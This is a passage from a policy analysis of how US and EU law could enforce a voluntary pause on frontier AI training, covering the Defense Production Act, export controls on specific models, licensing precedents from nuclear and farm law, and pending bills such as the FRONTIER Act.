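A developer might also claim that an order violated its right to free speech. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected expression, but one of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), let a judge forbid the posting of a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did. A limit on computing power would likewise apply regardless of what a model would output. A ban on publishing research would be far more vulnerable to this challenge. Alaga and Schuett's scheme includes a pause on related publications, but an order could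 omit it.

A developer could quickly take any of these arguments to court. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a Title I order to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and then to ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. If the judge granted it, the compulsory pause could end before it had achieved much.

### The power to make a signatory resume work

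In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I for the opposite purpose. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had ordered in January that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

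One of two demands Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon might have made was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. Anthropic would have called that a new product, since it sold Claude to nobody on those terms, and Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. The government would have answered that only the terms had changed. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

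The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards. That would look much more like ordering a new product, and Anthropic could have argued that it was being forced to express values it rejects. Some agencies say the Act can compel a company to make products it does not normally make, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly.

No Title I order against Anthropic is publicly known. The government instead tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", an attempt that Lawfare, a national security law publication, calls legally dubious. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that officials also discussed using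 the Act as leverage to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place.

Suppose a signatory has kept a pause for four months and the Pentagon orders it to finish a stronger model for military use. The company could object that it doesn't sell such a model, but it would risk prosecution if it refused and then lost in court. If it complied, section 4557 would protect it if the other signatories sued for breach of contract or tried to take its bond. A company that wanted to defect might welcome the order or quietly ask for one. Its rivals would probably see little reason to keep pausing.

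The drafters could reduce this risk by having the Pentagon join the approved agreement and promise not to order restricted work. The promise might be hard to enforce in wartime, but officials who wanted to break it would at least have to do so openly. If it required advance notice, the other signatories could suspend the pause before the ordered work began.

### Export controls and other emergency powers

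The government has already restricted a frontier model without using Title I. By early June 2026, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a review of new models before release, but the review was voluntary and gave officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A few days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models that were already in service.

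In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company switched off both models for all customers that night. It believed that officials were worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was minor. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

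Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department could act quickly because it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. The likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the legal analysis site Just Security. Violations of that law carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than Title I sets on its face.

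Officials could use the same method against a company that broke a pause. They could send it a letter the day they learned of the breach, without first winning in court. The company would lose its foreign customers and the help of its foreign engineers until it obtained a licence. It might have to switch off its models for everyone, as Anthropic did. The other signatories could keep selling, because a letter can go to a single company.

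But an export control does not cover the training run itself. A company could keep training in the United States with American staff, and one that expected a decisive lead might accept a few months without sales. The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether access to a model counts as the "release" or "export" of controlled technology, especially when the department is worried about answers the model has not yet given. The legal basis would be even more doubtful for a letter sent to punish a company for leaving a voluntary agreement, because the department would have to show that foreign access to the models threatened national security.

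The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his tariffs, lets the President block transactions in response to a threat from abroad. It applies to property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it is a very poor fit for an American company training its own model in its own data centre. The Communications Act lets the President close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a state or threat of war. A data centre is connected to such facilities, but counting its training chips as one would be a very broad reading of "facilities", and the government would be asking a court to accept that reading during a declared crisis.

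## How could a voluntary pause be turned into a licensing regime?

Congress could avoid most of the arguments about old statutes by passing a new one. A statute can bind developers that never signed anything, and it can make a training run unlawful until an official approves it. If the official later has doubts, they can suspend the approval to stop the run while they and the developer argue. Section 708 can't do this, because it relies on companies that choose to join and can withdraw by letter.

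A licence is government permission that a company needs before it begins an activity, and that officials can refuse or withdraw. To enforce a decree or a Title I order, officials have to show that the company disobeyed a valid order. Licensing makes the government's case simpler because a company that trains above the licensing limit without permission breaks the law by starting. Officials would still have to find the run, but then they would need to prove only its size.

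### How licensing works for nuclear reactors

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may operate a commercial reactor without a licence. An applicant sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its design, an analysis of possible accidents, its emergency plans and evidence that it can pay for and staff the plant. NRC staff review the application, the public can ask for a hearing, and the commission decides. The review can be slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 to add two reactors and got their licences in February 2012.

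Once a plant is running, the NRC's resident inspectors check it against the terms of its licence. The NRC can fine the owner more than $350,000 a day for each violation. It can also shut a plant before any hearing if safety requires it or the violation was wilful. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner later paid a $1.25 million fine, but it lost far more in power sales because neither reactor restarted until 1989.

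The same would be true of an AI licence. A fine of $350,000 a day is less than 2% of the $19 million that the company in the worked example gains daily. A suspension would stop the company sooner. If the licence also covered running models for customers, the regulator could threaten the company's existing business as well as its next model. A company that broke the pause could operate without antitrust immunity but not without such a licence.

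Licensing AI training would differ from licensing reactors in two ways. Engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour fairly well before it is built, but nobody can fully predict a model's abilities before training. A regulator would therefore have to base a training licence on the size of the run and the developer's safeguards, and require tests at set points before the run continued. Reactors also last for decades, while training runs last months, so a four-year review would amount to a ban.

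### What happens when a voluntary scheme has no penalties

Companies that object to licensing often offer to regulate themselves. The American chemical industry did this in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association required members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles, but the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them.

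*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, adjusting for the size and type of each plant. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) followed plants until 2001 and estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in that study was falling by about 4% a year.

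In a companion study, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care plants had more than two-thirds fewer accidents than they would have had otherwise. A likely explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Breaking an AI pause is more like polluting, since the company gains the lead and the public bears most of the risk. Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so unmeasured differences between members and non-members may explain part of the results. Still, the studies give little reason to expect a pause without penalties to hold.

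### Farm orders and the codes of 1933

Congress has made voluntary restraint compulsory before, and the system it created for farm products has lasted. The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 lets the Secretary of Agriculture make marketing agreements, some of which limit how much of a crop reaches the market. The Act exempts marketing agreements from antitrust law. An agreement binds only the handlers (the firms that pack and distribute the crop) that sign it, while a marketing order binds every handler in the area it covers.

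Before issuing an order, the Secretary holds a hearing. Normally the handlers of at least half the crop must sign a matching agreement, and two-thirds of the growers, by number or volume, must approve the order. If the handlers refuse, the Secretary can still issue the order if the growers approve and the Secretary finds that it is the only practical way to help the growers. A handler therefore can't avoid the order by refusing to sign. The Supreme Court upheld this system in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939).

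A raisin case shows how large the penalty for disobeying an order can be. The Hornes, a California family, refused to set aside the share of their crop that an order required. The government charged them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and about $200,000 more for disobeying. If the Hornes gained the market value by disobeying, the total of about $680,000 would deter a handler who faced at least a 71% chance of having to pay it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out the charges because the government had demanded the raisins themselves without paying for them. The Court distinguished this from limiting production, which is what a compute limit would do.

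The industry codes of 1933 failed. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, trade associations wrote codes of fair competition covering wages, hours and often prices. Once President Roosevelt approved a code, it was exempt from antitrust law and bound the whole trade, including companies that had opposed it. Each day of violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500. Many businesses broke the codes anyway, because undercutting a rival that obeyed was profitable and the government prosecuted few violators.

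In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court overturned the convictions of Brooklyn poultry dealers and struck down the industry code system. It held that Congress had given the President almost unlimited power to approve whatever rules an industry proposed, and that the dealers' local sales were beyond federal power. The ruling on local sales would hardly affect a law about frontier AI, which developers sell across the country. The ruling on presidential power would matter if Congress let AI companies write a pause and told the President to make it binding. To avoid that problem, Congress would have to say what the limit is for and how officials should set it.

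The 1933 Act also let the President require every business in a trade to hold a federal licence if destructive price or wage cutting continued. Roosevelt never used this power, and it expired after a year. Such a power does little to deter a company that expects officials not to use it.

The Bituminous Coal Act of 1937 used a tax instead. Coal producers could stay out of a price code, but those that did owed a tax of 19.5% of the sale price of their coal. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). A similar tax would cost the company in the worked example about $13.7 billion a year, nearly twice the $7 billion it would gain from a better model. Congress could use such a tax to make leaving a pause unprofitable without banning any training.

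### An order that takes effect when someone leaves

Congress could combine these ideas by passing the compulsory order in advance and leaving it on standby. Suppose five developers joined an approved pause. Under the statute, if an official certified that one of them had withdrawn or broken the agreement, nobody in the United States could train a model above the agreed compute limit without a licence. The order would bind that company, the other four and any start-up that never joined.

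If signatories had to give 15 days' notice and the official had three days to certify a withdrawal, the order would be in force before the company was free to resume. A company would then gain nothing by withdrawing openly. It would still profit from a secret breach until someone found it, so the statute would also need a penalty. Congress could set the penalty high enough to account for undetected breaches, which a private contract probably could not do, but the Constitution forbids excessive fines. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) required a jury for civil fraud penalties. A company would probably demand a jury here too, and the fine might come years after the order had stopped the training run.

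The threat of a standby order would keep a company in the pause only if the order were at least as strict as the agreement and lasted at least as long. If the order lapsed after 90 days and the agreement had a year to run, a company could leave to shorten its wait. The threat might also weaken cooperation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that American plants covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to keep voluntary commitments when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely when they had made the commitments under an explicit threat. A standby order would therefore work best alongside frequent inspection.

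An order that can take effect only after an agreement exists could also discourage companies from signing. A developer that wants to race will stay out, and the others may not sign without it. Congress could borrow from the farm law and provide that the order takes effect anyway if the largest developers haven't agreed by a certain date.

Someone has to start the licensing regime, and the President may not want to. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Congress could make the start nearly automatic. A 1984 hazardous-waste law did this by setting dates after which untreated waste could not be buried unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment rules by then. The agency issued the last set of rules in May 1990, the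 month they were due.

A withdrawal letter is easy to certify, but a breach is harder, and a technical panel with a short deadline would probably be better than a cabinet secretary at finding one. The companies should not decide whether a breach has occurred. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for everyone else. A start-up could argue that a rival's withdrawal letter does something similar. The government would answer that Congress had set the limit and the letter only activated it. It could cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Court allowed a tobacco inspection rule that depended on a vote of the growers.

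A company could also exploit the standby order. A developer that had just released the best model and expected its rivals to beat it in three months could withdraw, replacing an agreement that its rivals could leave with an order that they couldn't. The order would freeze the start-ups too. The statute could discourage this by making the company that triggered the order wait 90 days longer than the others for a licence, which would cost it about $1.75 billion at the illustrative rate. A company with an honest reason to leave, such as evidence that the pause was making things worse, would need another route, such as asking the panel to lift the limit for everyone.

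### What the bills in Congress would do

The bill closest to a licensing regime is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would license auditors instead of developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

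The Secretary could then suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", which would include training. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding for each renewal. Suspending one model for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

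The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, such as a cloud provider that kept supplying computing power. That would solve the boycott problem, because the provider would be obeying the government rather than its customer's rivals. The civil penalty is up to $10 million a day, about half the illustrative daily gain. But courts would also have to order a violator to comply, and individuals who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

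As written, the bill would not enforce a pause agreement. It requires the Secretary to find a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Breaking a pause to train an apparently safe model would not meet that test. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 calculations, so a developer could argue that a new run was exempt until it passed that mark.

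Another clause of the bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to those orders. Section 708 does not. A company that broke the pause could therefore argue that officials had acted unlawfully by approving it on that ground, and that the antitrust defence no longer applied. Title I orders would face the same objection. Congress could fix this by exempting approved agreements. It could also make the bill work as a standby order by letting the Secretary act when a signatory leaves or breaks an approved pause.

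Other bills have narrower powers, with one large exception:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in federal testing. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says developers that did not comply could not deploy an advanced model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. It would not stop them from training one. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the Energy Department would have to draw up a plan for permanent oversight.
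- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break it and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

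The Sanders-Casar bill is the only one of these that starts with a pause and moves towards something like licensing. Its summary does not define "corporate death penalty". If the term means dissolving the company, a court might be very reluctant to impose it, and a developer could doubt that anyone ever would.

### What state and European law can do

Existing state laws cannot stop a training run. California's transparency act can penalise a developer that departs from its published safety framework, but it does not limit training. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's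 office lists all three as laws that the FRONTIER Act would replace with federal rules. Those federal rules concern disclosure, audits and incident reports.

The European Union has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $2.1 billion, less than four months of the illustrative gain.

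The Commission can't order a halt to training in California, though a forbidden model would be less valuable without European customers. Article 93 of the Act does let a provider offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. A provider could perhaps offer to hold back its next model until the model passed agreed tests. Breaking that commitment would probably expose it to the same fine. Nobody has tested whether the Commission would accept a commitment about training, and a company would have to volunteer one.

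| Law or bill | Position in early December 2026 | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted, and under revision | Yes, if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not enacted | No, it restricts deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not enacted | Possibly, if the system could cause catastrophic harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not enacted | Yes, until a new regulator is ready |
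| California's frontier AI law | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Enacted | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcing it since August 2026 | No, but it can restrict sales in Europe |

The bills will expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Felstead wrote in June that nothing suggested a statutory duty to stop was imminent. The November elections improved the odds somewhat. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member is present, so a strict licensing law would need either Trump's signature or a good many Republican votes.

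Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. Her version would also leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill may lose some industry support as a result, because a single national rule was the main thing technology companies stood to gain. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law.

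### The case against licensing

The obvious objection to licensing is delay, as at Vogtle. An AI regulator that took four years over an application would hold back useful models along with dangerous ones. The signatories to a pause have already agreed to delay, so the objection applies mainly once the conditions for restarting are met. A statute can set deadlines, as the FRONTIER Act does by giving the Secretary 14 days to answer a developer that asks for an order to be lifted. Congress would also have to decide what happens when officials miss a deadline. Granting the licence automatically could let an understaffed office end the pause by accident, while refusing it automatically could let the office prolong the pause without ever deciding to. One answer is to grant the late licence only if an independent evaluator has certified that the model passed its tests.

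A licensing regime may not have enough government staff to run it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about the bill. The bill relies on private auditors partly to make up for the shortage, but government staff would still have to judge the auditors and read the training logs. A pause covering five developers and one compute limit would need far fewer staff than a system that judged every new model, which is a good reason to start with a narrow licence.

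Licensing can also protect the companies that already lead, as Ferguson suspected when he heard them ask for regulation. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, reserves its strictest audits for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licence that applied only above a high compute limit would spare most start-ups but stop the few trying to overtake the leaders, and a pause that let those few through would not last. Any pause that works will therefore protect incumbents to some extent. Congress can limit that protection by making the order expire unless lawmakers renew it.

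A compute limit can also go out of date as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. A standby statute should allow changes in both directions, with enough notice that a company halfway through a lawful training run isn't put in violation.

An American licence would not bind developers in China, which limits how long the order could sensibly last. If the American lead is as short as Amodei estimates, a two-year halt at home would probably lose it unless other countries stopped too. An agreement among American companies has the same problem, but its members can leave when they see a foreign rival catching up. Under a licensing law they would have to persuade the regulator before resuming, so the statute should require officials to review foreign progress every few months.

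The hardest objection is that a President could abuse the power. Threatening to withdraw a licence would be much easier than making the threat the Pentagon made against Anthropic in February. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and a hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges before a final order. An order with weak grounds could stop a company's training for 45 days, at an illustrative cost of about $860 million. A standby order that depended on a compute limit and a withdrawal letter would leave officials less room for abuse than a power to decide which models are dangerous.
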